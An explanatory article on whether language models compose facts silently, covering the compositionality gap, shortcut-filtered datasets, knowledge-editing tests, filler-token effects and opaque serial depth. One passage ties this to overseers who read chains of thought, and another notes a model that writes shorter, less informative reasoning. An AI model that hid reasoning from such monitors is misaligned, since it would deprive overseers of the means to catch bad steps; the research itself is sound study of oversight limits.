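# Do language models check their steps when they answer multi-step questions silently?

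## What is implicit multi-hop reasoning?

A language model (a program that continues a text by predicting what comes next) should complete "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" with "Lula", because Stevie Wonder sang the song and his mother's name was Lula. The prompt doesn't name Stevie Wonder. If the model reaches that answer by first identifying him as the singer, without writing his name, researchers call this implicit or latent multi-hop reasoning.

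Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) built their study, *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, around this example, which illustrates most of the basic vocabulary. A hop is one fact lookup. The example has two, from the song to its singer and from the singer to his mother. "Superstition" is the head entity, the one given in the question. Stevie Wonder is the bridge entity, which links the two facts, and Lula is the answer entity. A relation such as "singer" can be written as a function that takes one entity and returns another, so the answer is mother(singer(Superstition)). Using the result of one lookup as the input of the next is called composition. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) extends the notation to chains of any length. A k-hop question starts from a head entity and applies k relations in turn, passing through k − 1 bridge entities before reaching the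 answer.

"The mother of Stevie Wonder is" has the same answer but needs only one fact, which makes it a one-hop prompt. Researchers use such prompts to test which facts a model has stored. When they write that a model "knows" a fact, they usually mean little more than that it completes the one-hop prompt correctly.

Instead of reasoning implicitly, a model can write out the steps: the singer of "Superstition" is Stevie Wonder, Stevie Wonder's mother is Lula, so the answer is Lula. This intermediate text is called a chain of thought. In *Opening the Black Box*, a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) call this explicit reasoning and use "implicit" only for inference that happens entirely in a model's internal states.

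### How a transformer reaches its first answer word

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words; Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four of them for "Colosseum", according to Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*. It turns each token into a long vector of numbers and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The running vector at each token position is the residual stream. Every layer reads it and adds something to it:

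state after the layer = state before + attention output + MLP output

Attention brings in information from earlier positions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of methods for studying model internals, describes the MLP as the part that often retrieves factual knowledge. After the last layer, an output step converts the vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The model emits one token, appends it to the text and runs again.

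In each run, the model can use only the text so far and its weights, which are numbers set during training. Any information it has about Stevie Wonder's mother is stored in those weights, in a form that nobody wrote by hand.

In an idealised run on the example, attention at the position of "Superstition" can gather the words "the singer of" because they come earlier, and an MLP can then add information about Stevie Wonder to the residual stream. At the final position, attention would retrieve that information, and a later MLP would produce "Lula". Yang and colleagues found evidence of such a route, which was strong for some kinds of question and weak for others.

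The order of steps matters because the layers run once, from bottom to top. Suppose a model has 32 layers and identifies Stevie Wonder only at layer 25. It has seven layers left to find his mother, and the layer that could have supplied her name may already have run. A longer prompt does not help much, since it adds positions that are processed in parallel but no more layers. Until the model has written its first answer token, it also has no text of its own to use.

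Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, measure this limit as the length of the longest sequence of elementary operations that a model can carry out between one readable token and the next. For Google's Gemma 3 models, their upper bounds range from 4,490 operations (the 1B model) to 11,662 (the 27B model). These operations are single additions, multiplications and the like, so the bounds do not translate into a number of hops.

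The number of layers limits how many hops a model can perform, but how many hops a given number of layers allows is less settled. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) argues, assuming a conjecture from complexity theory, that transformers generally cannot solve k-hop composition unless the number of layers grows with k. That growth can be slower than one layer per hop. On the synthetic task in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024), one extra layer roughly doubled the number of hops a model could handle, apparently because the model can join hops in pairs and then join the pairs. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) proves that a single-layer transformer can answer k-hop questions if it writes the intermediate results, whereas the paper's own single-pass designs need k layers. When a model with dozens of layers fails at two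 hops, the number of layers is probably not the whole explanation, though the location of each fact within those layers may be.

The description "a fixed number of layers" also needs a caveat for looped transformers, which send their state through the same layers several times before emitting a token. Fortune (2026) covered reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra works this way, but OpenAI has not published the design. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. They think a two- or threefold increase over OpenAI's previous models is possible. Looping would raise the limit on the number of silent steps but not remove it.

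Implicit multi-hop reasoning matters to people who oversee models by reading their chains of thought, because they can catch a bad step only if the model writes it down. Balesni, Korbak and Evans add in *Lessons from studying two-hop latent reasoning* that two-hop answering is so basic that a model that can't do it silently would probably also have to write out its reasoning on many complex tasks.

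### Three ways to look inside

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property, such as the identity of the singer, from a model's internal states. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues give the example of information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

The logit lens needs no training. It applies the model's output step to an intermediate state to show which words the model would predict if no further layers acted. The same reservation applies here, because "Stevie" may appear halfway through the layers and have no effect on the answer.

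Activation patching directly tests whether an internal state affects the output, by replacing it with a state from another run. Lincroft and colleagues take a state from a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and insert it into a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the output changes from "Rome" to "Paris", that state was enough to produce the difference. In the song example, an experimenter could insert a state from a run on the same sentence with "Thriller" as the song. If the model is composing, and the patch replaces the state that holds the bridge entity, the answer should become the name of Michael Jackson's mother.

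### Four things the model might be doing

A correct "Lula" can come about in several ways, and so can a wrong name. Four candidate processes cover most of the ground.

- Associative recall. The training text linked "Superstition" with Lula often enough for the one to call up the other, and Stevie Wonder plays no part. This is a shortcut, a route to the answer that skips the bridge entity.
- Unchecked composition. The model finds the singer, uses the result to find the mother, and outputs what it gets.
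- Checked composition. The model does the same, but some further computation tests whether the facts fit together, with each other and with the question, and changes the answer if they do not. This test is consistency checking.
- Gap-filling. The model lacks a fact it needs and produces something of the right type, here a woman's name. A specific, fluent answer that arises in this way is a confabulation.

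Implicit multi-hop reasoning is not sharply separated from other ways of answering. Yang and colleagues doubt that a single algorithm governs a model's predictions, and expect a mixture of methods, from shallow matching of words that often occur together to true multi-hop reasoning. *Layer-Order Inversion* raises a case between recall and composition, in which a model has learned "mother of the singer of" as one relation and goes from a song to the singer's mother in a single step.

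Besides checking its steps or making things up, a model can compose the steps without checking them, which may be the most ordinary case. Evaluating mother(singer(Superstition)) requires no comparison between facts. A spreadsheet with one lookup nested inside another would return "Lula" every time, and if somebody had typed the wrong singer into the first table, it would return that singer's mother. So a correct answer is not evidence of a check, even when the model demonstrably went through the bridge entity to get it. A confabulated answer doesn't prove that no check took place, either. "Mary" is a false but consistent name for Stevie Wonder's mother, so it would pass a test of whether the facts fit together.

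Telling the processes apart requires comparing three cases. In the first, a model that has both facts is given the original question. In the second, the same question goes to a model that can name the singer but has no information about his mother. The third case uses a false-premise question, "Who is the mother of the woman who originally sang 'Superstition'?", which has no correct direct answer because no such woman exists.

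| Process | Model has both facts | Model lacks the mother's name | False premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associative recall | "Lula" | "Lula" if the song-to-mother link exists anyway; otherwise nothing to recall | "Lula", because the song title is still there |
| Unchecked composition | "Lula" | Whatever the one-hop prompt gives, right or wrong | "Lula"; the word "woman" has no effect |
| Checked composition | "Lula" | No answer that clashes with the other facts; abstention only if the check also covers absent facts | A correction or an objection |
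| Gap-filling | No gap to fill | A plausible woman's name | A plausible name, perhaps by way of some female singer |

When the model has both facts, recall and both kinds of composition give the same answer, so accuracy alone is weak evidence of which method it used. When it lacks the mother's name, composition can be followed by gap-filling in the same run. The first lookup succeeds and the second finds nothing, but the output step still has to rank every token in the vocabulary. Checking whether the two-hop and one-hop prompts produce the same wrong name is informative in this case.

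The false premise version bears most directly on checking, but its results can be hard to interpret. A model might object because its training included many similar trick questions. It might also register the mismatch internally and still answer "Lula", assuming the person asking wrote "woman" by mistake. A prompt that breaks off at "is" leaves less room for an objection than a question does, because it invites a name. If the model writes a sentence about who sang the song before correcting itself, the correction is no longer silent.

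A model can know both facts needed for a two-hop question and still answer it wrong. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí et al., 2026) describes models that can name X as Y's closest friend and say when X was born, but fail on "When was Y's closest friend born?" In the paper's controlled experiments, this failure persisted when the models answered 97% of the one-hop questions correctly. To find out whether a model lacks a fact or fails to combine the two, we have to ask it the one-hop questions as well.

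### Consistency and confidence

Researchers use "consistency" for at least three things. Yang and colleagues compute a consistency score by comparing two probability distributions, the model's predictions after the two-hop prompt (p₂) and after the matching one-hop prompt (p₁):

score = −½ H(p₂, p₁) − ½ H(p₁, p₂)

H is the cross-entropy, which measures how badly one distribution predicts the other, so a higher score means closer agreement. The experimenter makes this comparison from outside the model, across two separate runs. The score is designed not to depend on whether the answers are true, so a model that answers "Mary" to both prompts can do well even if that answer is wrong. This helps show whether the second hop uses what the model has stored, correct or not.

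Consistency can also mean that a model gives the same answer when a question is repeated or reworded. This comparison also happens outside any single run, and an error the model makes every time will pass it. Consistency checking inside the model requires a computation within the run that detects a conflict between facts and changes the output. The nested spreadsheet lookup would score perfectly on both outside measures even though it checks nothing.

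"Confidence" also has several meanings. Token probability is the probability the model assigns to a particular next token. A low probability for "Lula" may reflect doubt about the name, or only the fact that "a" and "named" are also good ways to continue after "is". Stated confidence is what the model writes when someone asks how sure it is. This is also generated text, and it may or may not match the token probabilities. Confidence can also mean an absence of hedging, which is a matter of style. If "Mary" has a probability of 0.2 and every other token has less, a model that always emits its top-ranked token will write "Mary" with no more hedging than if the probability were 0.95. A reader therefore can't conclude from an unhedged sentence alone that the model was sure.

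### Missing from the weights or missing from the text

All the versions of the example so far rely on facts stored in the weights. People also ask models questions about documents they provide, so a fact can be missing from the weights, the document, or both. Yang and colleagues note that models can infer "Lula" when the prompt supplies both facts, that the singer is Stevie Wonder and that his mother is Lula. A model with no stored information about the family could do this, since the prompt contains everything it needs.

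The reverse case, where a fact is missing from the supplied text but may well be in the weights, causes more confusion. For example, a model might be given a short biography of Stevie Wonder that leaves out his parents, then asked for his mother's name. If the model was told to answer only from the biography, "Lula" is true but unsupported, and the model should have abstained (declined to answer). Otherwise, "Lula" is correct. A test that leaves a fact out of a document therefore measures whether a model notices what the document lacks, which is a different ability from noticing what it never learned. A single chain can also draw on both sources, with the song's singer in the document and the singer's mother in the weights.

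## How often do models get the right answer without writing steps?

In 2022, Ofir Press and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-3 models questions such as "What is the calling code of the birthplace of Frida Kahlo?" They also asked for the two facts separately: where Kahlo was born, and what Mexico's calling code is. In *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*, they define the compositionality gap as the share of two-hop questions that a model gets wrong, counting only those for which it gets both single facts right:

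gap = (both facts right, two-hop answer wrong) ÷ (both facts right)

Suppose a model knows both facts behind 80 out of 100 questions and answers 48 of those 80 correctly. It misses 32, so its gap is 32/80, or 40%. The other 20 questions don't count, because a wrong answer there may only mean that the model lacks a fact.

"Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models" tests GPT-3 models mainly on Compositional Celebrities, a dataset of about 8,600 questions. Each question combines two facts that are probably common in training text but rarely appear together. When the models answered both single-fact questions correctly, they still got the combined question wrong about 40% of the time. This rate did not fall as the models got larger. Larger models knew more single facts, but their accuracy on the combined questions improved more slowly.

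### Does the gap close in newer models?

Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, repeated the measurement on models newer than GPT-3 and found that size helps, up to a point. In Meta's Llama 3 family, the gap fell from 72% in the 1B model (one billion weights) to 39% in the 405B model. In OLMo 2, an open family from the Allen Institute for AI, it fell from 74% at 1B to 49% at 32B. The improvement slowed as the models grew, and Llama's instruction-tuned 405B model did no better than its 70B model.

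These percentages are averages over four tasks with 100 examples each. Only two of the tasks chain facts about the world (from a park to its country's capital, and from a book to its author's birth year). The other two are finding a word's opposite and translating that into Spanish, and adding 100 to a number and doubling the result. The prompts were bare pairs of inputs and outputs, whereas Press and colleagues wrote full questions. For both reasons, the 39% is not directly comparable with the 40% from 2022.

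Results also vary too much for a single average to describe them well. On a wider set of 18 tasks, the 3B Llama model failed 20% to 100% of the compositions whose separate steps it could do, depending on the task. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) likewise describes two-hop failures in earlier studies as unstable across domains and settings. On *Omanic* (2026), a benchmark that annotates every step of its multi-hop questions, direct answers were right only about 60% of the time even when the model had answered all the single-hop questions correctly.

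Models can fail at multi-step questions when they don't write out steps, even if the prompt contains all the facts they need. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which the prompt gives three people's birth years, then says that each of three other people was born in the same year as one of the first three. The question asks for the birth year of someone in the second group, so the model has to find the matching person and then that person's year. Guessing among the three years scores 33.3%, and no model in the study reliably did better, even with 8B parameters and a trillion tokens of training text. Rewording the prompt and changing the answer format did not help.

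That result is hard to reconcile with the Llama figures unless the two tests measure partly different things. A model asked for the birth year of a famous book's author may have seen the title and the year together during training. That association helps little when the prompt supplies the years. The study's models were also much smaller than frontier models and probably saw far less text, so their failure is weak evidence of what the largest models can do.

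### Greenblatt's two-hop and three-hop questions

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tested larger models in January 2026. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning on natural facts*, he chained together facts that the models already knew and required them to answer immediately, without a chain of thought. In one question, the model must name the element whose atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died. To answer, it must recall that Tesla died at 86 and that element 86 is radon. Few texts have probably linked Tesla to radon in this way, so the model is unlikely to get the answer from a learned association between the two.

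| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | about 60% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | about 31% | 7% |

Greenblatt designed the questions to limit lucky guesses, but any single correct answer could still be one. Famous people tend to die between the ages of 60 and 90, for example, so a model could improve its odds on the Tesla question by picking an element with an atomic number in that range. Every model he tested scored at or near chance on four-hop questions, so such guesses can't explain much of Gemini's 34% on three-hop questions unless those were far easier to guess.

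Gemini's scores are close to what we would expect if each step succeeded independently. This is a calculation, not something Greenblatt measured. A two-hop question requires one composition and a three-hop question requires two. If each composition succeeds 60% of the time, independently of the other, Gemini should get 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of three-hop questions right. It got 34%. For Claude Opus 4, the same calculation gives about 10%, and the observed score was 7%.

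This doesn't prove that the models worked step by step. Any process whose success rate falls by about two fifths with each extra hop would produce the same pair of scores. Associative recall might do so, since text linking the start of a chain to its end presumably gets rarer as the chain gets longer. The 60% also depends on both recalling the facts and combining them. If the model recalls each fact with probability r, independence predicts a three-hop score of 36% divided by r, or 40% when r is 0.9. That is still close to 34%, so the data can't separate the two versions. The averages also don't show whether a given composition fails at random or every time.

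### The effect of meaningless extra tokens

Gemini scored 34% on three-hop questions when Greenblatt inserted the numbers from 1 to 300 between the question and the answer, and 18% without them. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) also reports the 18% score. The numbers are filler tokens, which carry no information about the question. Repeating the question several times had a similar effect. The two-hop scores in the table were also measured with filler tokens.

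Brauer and colleagues found smaller gains in two open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. One question in their two-hop test asks for the last letter of the name of the capital of Haryana, an Indian state. The first hop is recalling a fact and the second is spelling, so the task is probably easier than Greenblatt's. Guesses should also be right more than one time in 26, because some letters end names much more often than others.

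| Model | Task | Without filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Three recalled facts (Greenblatt) | 18% | 34% |
| DeepSeek V3 | Fact, then last letter (Brauer and colleagues) | 61% | 70% |
| Kimi K2 | Fact, then last letter (Brauer and colleagues) | 69% | 75% |
| Qwen 3 480B | Fact, then last letter (Brauer and colleagues) | 43% | 47% |

The benefit from filler is surprisingly large, given that it adds positions but no layers. The extra positions may help by giving the model more places to retrieve and hold facts before it answers. Consistent with this, the filler in Brauer and colleagues' experiments helped only when it came after the question, and scrambled sequences helped less than orderly ones.

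That explanation may not cover every case. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 frontier models on arithmetic and on counting variables in computer code. Filler raised accuracy by up to 13 percentage points, but the best kind of filler differed between models and tasks. In one multiplication test with Qwen3-235B, the gain remained even when the researchers stopped the filler positions from reading anything earlier in the prompt, so those positions can't have been working on the question. They may have helped by changing where the model directs its attention, or by moving the answer to a later position.

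A silent accuracy score therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model. The same Gemini model scored 18% and 34% on the same type of question with different prompts. The higher score is a better guide to how much the model could work out without writing it down, but it may still be too low, since there is no reason to think that 300 counting tokens help as much as any prompt could.

### Models released later in 2026

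*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 37 benchmarks without a chain of thought. By September 2026, Astra had answered all 1,000 questions correctly on the "n-hop lookup" benchmark, including chains of ten hops. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 had scored 63%. Filler made no difference to Astra's score on this benchmark because the score was already perfect.

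The post does not say whether the model has to recall the links in each chain or finds them in the prompt. If the prompt supplies them, the test measures how well a model follows links it is given, and the 100% can't be compared with Gemini's 34%. The two OpenAI models also ran under somewhat different conditions. GPT-5.5 ran with reasoning off and gave eight answers per question, while Astra ran at a low reasoning setting with a new system prompt and gave one. These differences seem too small to explain a 37-point jump.

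It takes some effort to stop current models from reasoning before they answer. Baherwani and colleagues disabled the reasoning option, showed the model examples of immediate answers, and began its reply with "Answer:" so that it had to give the answer next. This did not always work. Some word lists used as filler caused Qwen3.5-397B to produce long outputs instead, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. In the Astra tests, the interface reported no hidden reasoning tokens.

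Astra's system prompt included an instruction to answer from immediate recall and the words "do not verify, do not reconsider". Nobody knows whether such an instruction changes what happens inside the model's layers. But a test with this instruction is poorly suited to detecting silent checking, even if the model is capable of it.

Astra did much worse on some other silent tasks in the same collection. It scored 31% on sudoku, 24% on crosswords and 15% on KenKen, a number puzzle in which the entries must satisfy arithmetic rules. These puzzles require many entries to fit together, but they also require far more search than a lookup does. Either demand could have caused the failures, so the scores don't establish that Astra can't check for consistency silently.

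OpenAI's documents don't settle how well Astra combines recalled facts. The *Safety overview* (2026) for the model gives no score for silent multi-hop questions. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that Astra tends to write shorter and less informative chains of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and seems to have less "propensity and necessity for verbalizing its reasoning". This could mean that Astra reasons better silently, or that it does the same work and reports less of it.

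### What accuracy cannot show

Khandelwal and Pavlick used the logit lens to look inside the 3B Llama model on questions where it knew both facts and got the two-hop answer right. When the model translated a word's opposite into Spanish, they could see the opposite appear before the translation. When it went from a film to its director's birth year, they found no sign of the director. Across tasks, the strength of the intermediate signal accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in accuracy (r² = 0.22). The lens can miss information held in a form it doesn't decode, so the model may still have represented the director. But a correct answer alone doesn't show whether the model went through the intermediate step. Datasets such as SOCRATES are designed to exclude questions that a model could answer by a shortcut, and other researchers train models on invented facts to control what the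 models have seen.

Wrong answers are just as ambiguous. Brauer and colleagues also asked DeepSeek V3 to add two recalled numbers, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. When it got the sum wrong, its internal states often contained both numbers but not the correct sum. A model that had never learned tungsten's atomic number would also be marked wrong. Measuring the compositionality gap removes some of this ambiguity because researchers test each fact separately, but it doesn't show whether the model retrieved the bridge entity when it failed a two-hop question.

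## Is a right answer worked out or recalled by association?

The question about the mother of the singer of "Superstition" has a weakness as a test, because a biography of Stevie Wonder is likely to mention both the song and Lula. A model may therefore have learned to link the song directly to Lula. This form of associative recall is called a subject-answer shortcut.

A model can also take a relation-answer shortcut, ignoring the head entity and picking an answer that is common for that kind of question. Yang, Kassner and colleagues give an example in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, which asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The answer is the United States, which hosted in 1984. It has held the Summer Games more often than any other country, so it is a decent guess whoever the question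 is about. A model could also get the answer from Johansson's name alone, since she is American and plenty of text links her with the United States for reasons unrelated to the Olympics.

### Filtering out the shortcuts

The researchers tried to exclude both shortcuts from a dataset called SOCRATES, which they first released in November 2024. Companies rarely disclose their training text, so outsiders usually can't look up which names a model has seen together. The researchers searched large public text collections instead, and dropped questions whose head and answer might have appeared together in training, whatever the text said about them. An article that mentions Johansson and the United States is grounds for dropping the question, even if it never mentions the Olympics.

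They also removed questions that a model might answer by guessing or by matching part of the wording. "The capital of the country where Tokyo Tower stands" has this problem because it contains the answer, Tokyo. Deleting the head entity is a good way to expose a guess. If a model still answers "the United States" when "a certain person" replaces Johansson's name, its correct answer about Johansson isn't evidence that it looked up her birth year.

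The score on the remaining questions, called latent composability, is the share of two-hop questions that a model answers correctly without written steps, among those for which it knows both facts. It equals 100% minus the compositionality gap. SOCRATES uses different criteria from the older measurements to select questions.

The best models of 2024 reached about 80% when the bridge entity was a country, but only about 5% when it was a year. Their overall latent composability was low, and they did much better when they wrote out the steps. The overall score depends on the mix of questions. If a hypothetical test had 10 questions that go through a country and 90 that go through a year, a model with those scores would average 12.5% (8 + 4.5 correct out of 100). That average would hide the model's reliable performance on country questions, but the 80% would be just as misleading as a measure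 of silent reasoning in general.

Countries may be easier because there are few of them and training text contains many facts about each, whereas "1984" appears in many unrelated contexts. Countries are also easier to guess, since a surname can suggest a nationality. A model that guesses Japan from a name can then look up Japan's capital. That would be composition with a guessed first step, and a search for text containing both the person and Tokyo wouldn't detect it. Yang and colleagues found bridge entities in the models' internal states more often on the types of question with higher composability, but a guessed country would appear there too.

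No filter of this kind can be complete, because public collections contain only part of what a company trains on, and a person may appear under a nickname or in another language. The filter also removes pairs that appeared together in training even if the model still reached the answer by combining facts. The pairs that never appear together are probably more obscure than average. Counting only facts that the model can recall partly corrects for this. But a model may recall an obscure fact when asked directly and still fail to use it in a chain, in which case SOCRATES understates what the model can do with familiar facts.

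### How often do the head and the answer appear together?

In *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models*, Ju, Chen and colleagues (2024) counted how often the first and last entities of a chain appear together in English Wikipedia. They used 3,000 chains of two to four hops from MQuAKE, a dataset built from the public database Wikidata. In more than two thirds of the chains, the two entities appeared together at least once, and in some cases over 10,000 times. Counts from a 10-billion-token sample of Dolma, an open collection of training text, showed a similar pattern, with a correlation of 0.74 between the two sets. A model could therefore answer many unfiltered questions of this kind by associating the subject directly with the answer.

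Even if a question's subject and answer often appear together in training text, the model may not have recalled the answer by association. One question in the dataset asks where the manufacturer of Fanta has its headquarters. Text explaining that Coca-Cola makes Fanta and is based in Atlanta puts "Fanta" near "Atlanta", but it also states both facts needed to work out the answer, so a model trained on it could do either. Some of the co-occurrence counts also look too high. Ju and colleagues report 25,834 for "Fanta" and "Atlanta" in Wikipedia, which seems implausible for a soft drink and may include longer words such as "Fantasy".

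A count of zero doesn't rule out a shortcut either. For another question, about the head of state of the country where Jerry Rivers is a citizen, the dataset's answer is Donald Trump. The two names never appeared together in either collection. But a model with no information about Rivers could easily answer "Donald Trump" to any English question about a head of state. Filtering by co-occurrence alone would keep this question, so a dataset also needs a check for guessing.

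### Changing one fact to see what follows

Knowledge editing offers a more direct test. An edit adjusts a model's weights so that it gives a new answer to a one-hop question. Suppose an edit makes the model name Michael Jackson as the singer of "Superstition", and the model is then asked who the singer's mother is. If it works out the answer in steps, it should now say "Katherine", Jackson's mother. If it has stored a direct link from the song to Lula, Stevie Wonder's mother, it should still say "Lula".

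Ju and colleagues applied three editing methods to two older models, GPT-J (6B) and Meta's LLaMA-2 (7B). After each edit, they asked the multi-hop question in three wordings, with examples of direct answers and no written steps. The ranges below cover the three methods. In every row except the top one, each figure is the percentage of cases in which the outcome occurred for at least one wording, so a case can count in more than one row.

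| Outcome | GPT-J | LLaMA-2 |
|---|---|---|
| The edit failed on the one-hop questions | 33–40% | 25–44% |
| New answer, as composition predicts | 9–23% | 12–20% |
| Old answer, as a shortcut predicts | 15–19% | 21–24% |
| Some other wrong answer | 44–51% | 39–58% |

The old answer persisted more often when the two ends of the chain frequently appeared together in text, which fits the shortcut explanation. But the new answer was also more common for these chains. Both rates were higher on chains with more than ten co-occurrences than on the full dataset, for every method and both models. With the MEND method on GPT-J, old answers rose from 19% to 26% and new answers from 23% to 29%. If frequent co-occurrence mainly caused shortcuts, we would expect fewer successful updates among these chains. Perhaps models handle well-known entities better in every respect.

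A model can also reach an old answer by combining facts. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) argues that fine-tuning (further training on new examples) stores a fact as an answer to output, but the second hop needs it as an entity to look up. In the song example, an edited model might answer "Michael Jackson" when asked for the singer, but still use Stevie Wonder in the two-hop question and so answer "Lula". According to the paper, models combine new facts more often than their existing knowledge if training stores the new facts in the form that the second hop uses. If the editing methods in the table have the same defect as fine-tuning, the 15–24% of cases with old answers overstate the role of shortcuts.

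A changed answer is much easier to interpret. Hardly any training text probably linked "Superstition" with Katherine Jackson, so a model that answers "Katherine" after the edit has almost certainly used the new singer to find her. The 9–23% of cases with new answers are therefore decent evidence that even these older models composed some of the time. That range underestimates how often they did so, because many edits failed outright and two thirds of the chains had three or four hops.

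Ju and colleagues then tried to erase the shortcuts. For chains with more than ten co-occurrences, they found the neurons (individual units in the MLPs) that contributed most to the multi-hop answer and set them to zero. Old answers became less common in all six combinations of model and method, with drops ranging from half a percentage point to ten points. Correct new answers rose by less than three points in five combinations and fell in the sixth. If a shortcut had been blocking a working chain of lookups, removing it should have produced a larger rise in correct answers. The erasure may mostly have made the model less likely to produce the old word, regardless of how it reached that word.

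### Counting skipped hops from neuron activity

*Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (2024) estimates how often an unedited model skips a hop and still gets the right answer. For each fact, the method identifies the neurons that contribute most to the answer when the model is asked a one-hop question about it. It then measures how active those neurons are during the two-hop question. If the activity for either fact falls well below a threshold based on the one-hop questions, the paper counts the answer as a shortcut.

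The experiment used a dataset of 4,550 two-hop questions about popular entities, and left out those for which a model lacked one or both facts. The table gives the percentage of correct answers that the method counted as shortcuts.

| Model | No written steps | Written steps, no examples | Written steps, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 9% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 39% | 36% | 11% |
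| LLaMA3-8B | 28% | 4% | 2% |

It makes sense that written steps reduce these figures, because a model has to retrieve the fact that George Eliot wrote *Middlemarch* in order to write it down. The drop also means that a model's written reasoning is a poor guide to how it answers silently, since it may use both facts when it writes out the steps and only one when it doesn't.

The figures for silent answers depend on what counts as a skipped hop. In most of the supposed shortcuts, the neurons for the second fact were active and those for the first were not. For one of the paper's questions, where the author of *Middlemarch* died, this pattern would mean that the model retrieved George Eliot's death in London without retrieving the fact that she wrote the book. That is an odd shortcut, because the fact it uses is about Eliot, the bridge entity. The model may have associated "died" with a common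 answer such as London. Or it may have identified Eliot through neurons that the method missed, in which case it didn't skip anything.

Switching neurons off gives some support both to the view that models work out the answer and to the view that they recall it by association. When the researchers silenced the neurons for both facts, 64% to 92% of the previously correct answers became wrong, depending on the model. Silencing the same number of random neurons made 4% to 26% wrong, so the identified neurons clearly matter. But silencing only the neurons for the first fact made just 32% to 38% wrong. Either the models often didn't need the first fact, or they had another way to retrieve it.

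Researchers also dispute whether these neurons store knowledge or patterns in how words are used, as Ju and colleagues, who used the same technique, acknowledge. In their GPT-J results, a multi-hop question shared 3.4% of the important neurons of its one-hop questions when the head and answer rarely co-occurred, and 2.9% when they co-occurred more often. The difference is in the direction the shortcut explanation predicts, but it is too small to be more than weak evidence.

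### Why associations are easy to learn

Training on ordinary text may lead models to take shortcuts. In *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, Zhang, Li and Wu (2024) fine-tuned models on 20 pairs of invented facts, for example that the capital of Andoria is Copperton and that Copperton is famous for its lions. One version of the text stated each fact directly, in ten phrasings. The other required the model to infer the link. It might give each of three cities a colour and then state that the capital of Andoria has the colour green. The right city therefore appears alongside the country no more often than the wrong ones do.

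Models trained on the direct statements could answer simple questions perfectly, but they gave the right city about the same probability after "The capital city of Andoria is" as after "The capital city of Andoria is not". They had learned to associate the two names but had mostly not learned that one was the capital of the other.

This carried over to two-hop questions, such as which animal Andoria's capital is famous for. Llama 3 8B got 38.8% of these right after training on direct statements and 92.5% after training on the indirect text, although it answered every simple question correctly in both cases. The 70B model did no better, at 35.0% and 91.2%. With only 20 pairs of facts, the exact percentages are not very reliable, but the gap also appeared in Google's Gemma 7B.

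Invented facts are an alternative to filtering. Nobody has written about Andoria, so a model can't already have an association to recall. Balesni and colleagues also used invented facts. Their models could combine an invented fact with a natural one, but failed to combine two invented facts. The 92.5% result suggests that this failure is not inevitable, and that how the training text presents a fact can determine whether a model can use it in a chain.

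Even when the facts are invented, a model can learn shortcuts during the experiment. Karmim and colleagues trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. For one group of people, the text also included two-hop statements, such as when a person's friend was born. In the best condition, the models correctly answered 76% of two-hop questions about people in this group who were left out of the later question-answering practice. They scored 1% on two-hop questions about people outside the group, although they correctly answered 82% of the one-hop questions about them.

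Accuracy depended heavily on the type of statement. When the researchers used only two-hop statements that named the friend, accuracy stayed at 2%. Statements that left the friend out, and so put the person directly next to the friend's birthday, raised it to between 54% and 71%. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the models had learned associations tied to particular people rather than a reusable way of composing facts. A model can therefore score well on questions it hasn't practised while being almost completely unable to compose facts. The models had fewer than a billion parameters, though, and it is still unknown whether larger ones would learn more from related facts in ordinary long documents.

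### Newer models

The SOCRATES scores are for models that are now two years old, and the newer evidence comes from differently built tests. Greenblatt attributes much of the earlier success on silent two-hop questions to memorisation and shortcuts. Gemini 3 Pro's 60% score on his own questions, such as the one about Tesla's age and radon, is harder to explain that way. The bridge in that example is also a number, as in the year questions that the 2024 models mostly failed. The 5% figure for years may well be out of date, but confirming that would require rerunning SOCRATES.

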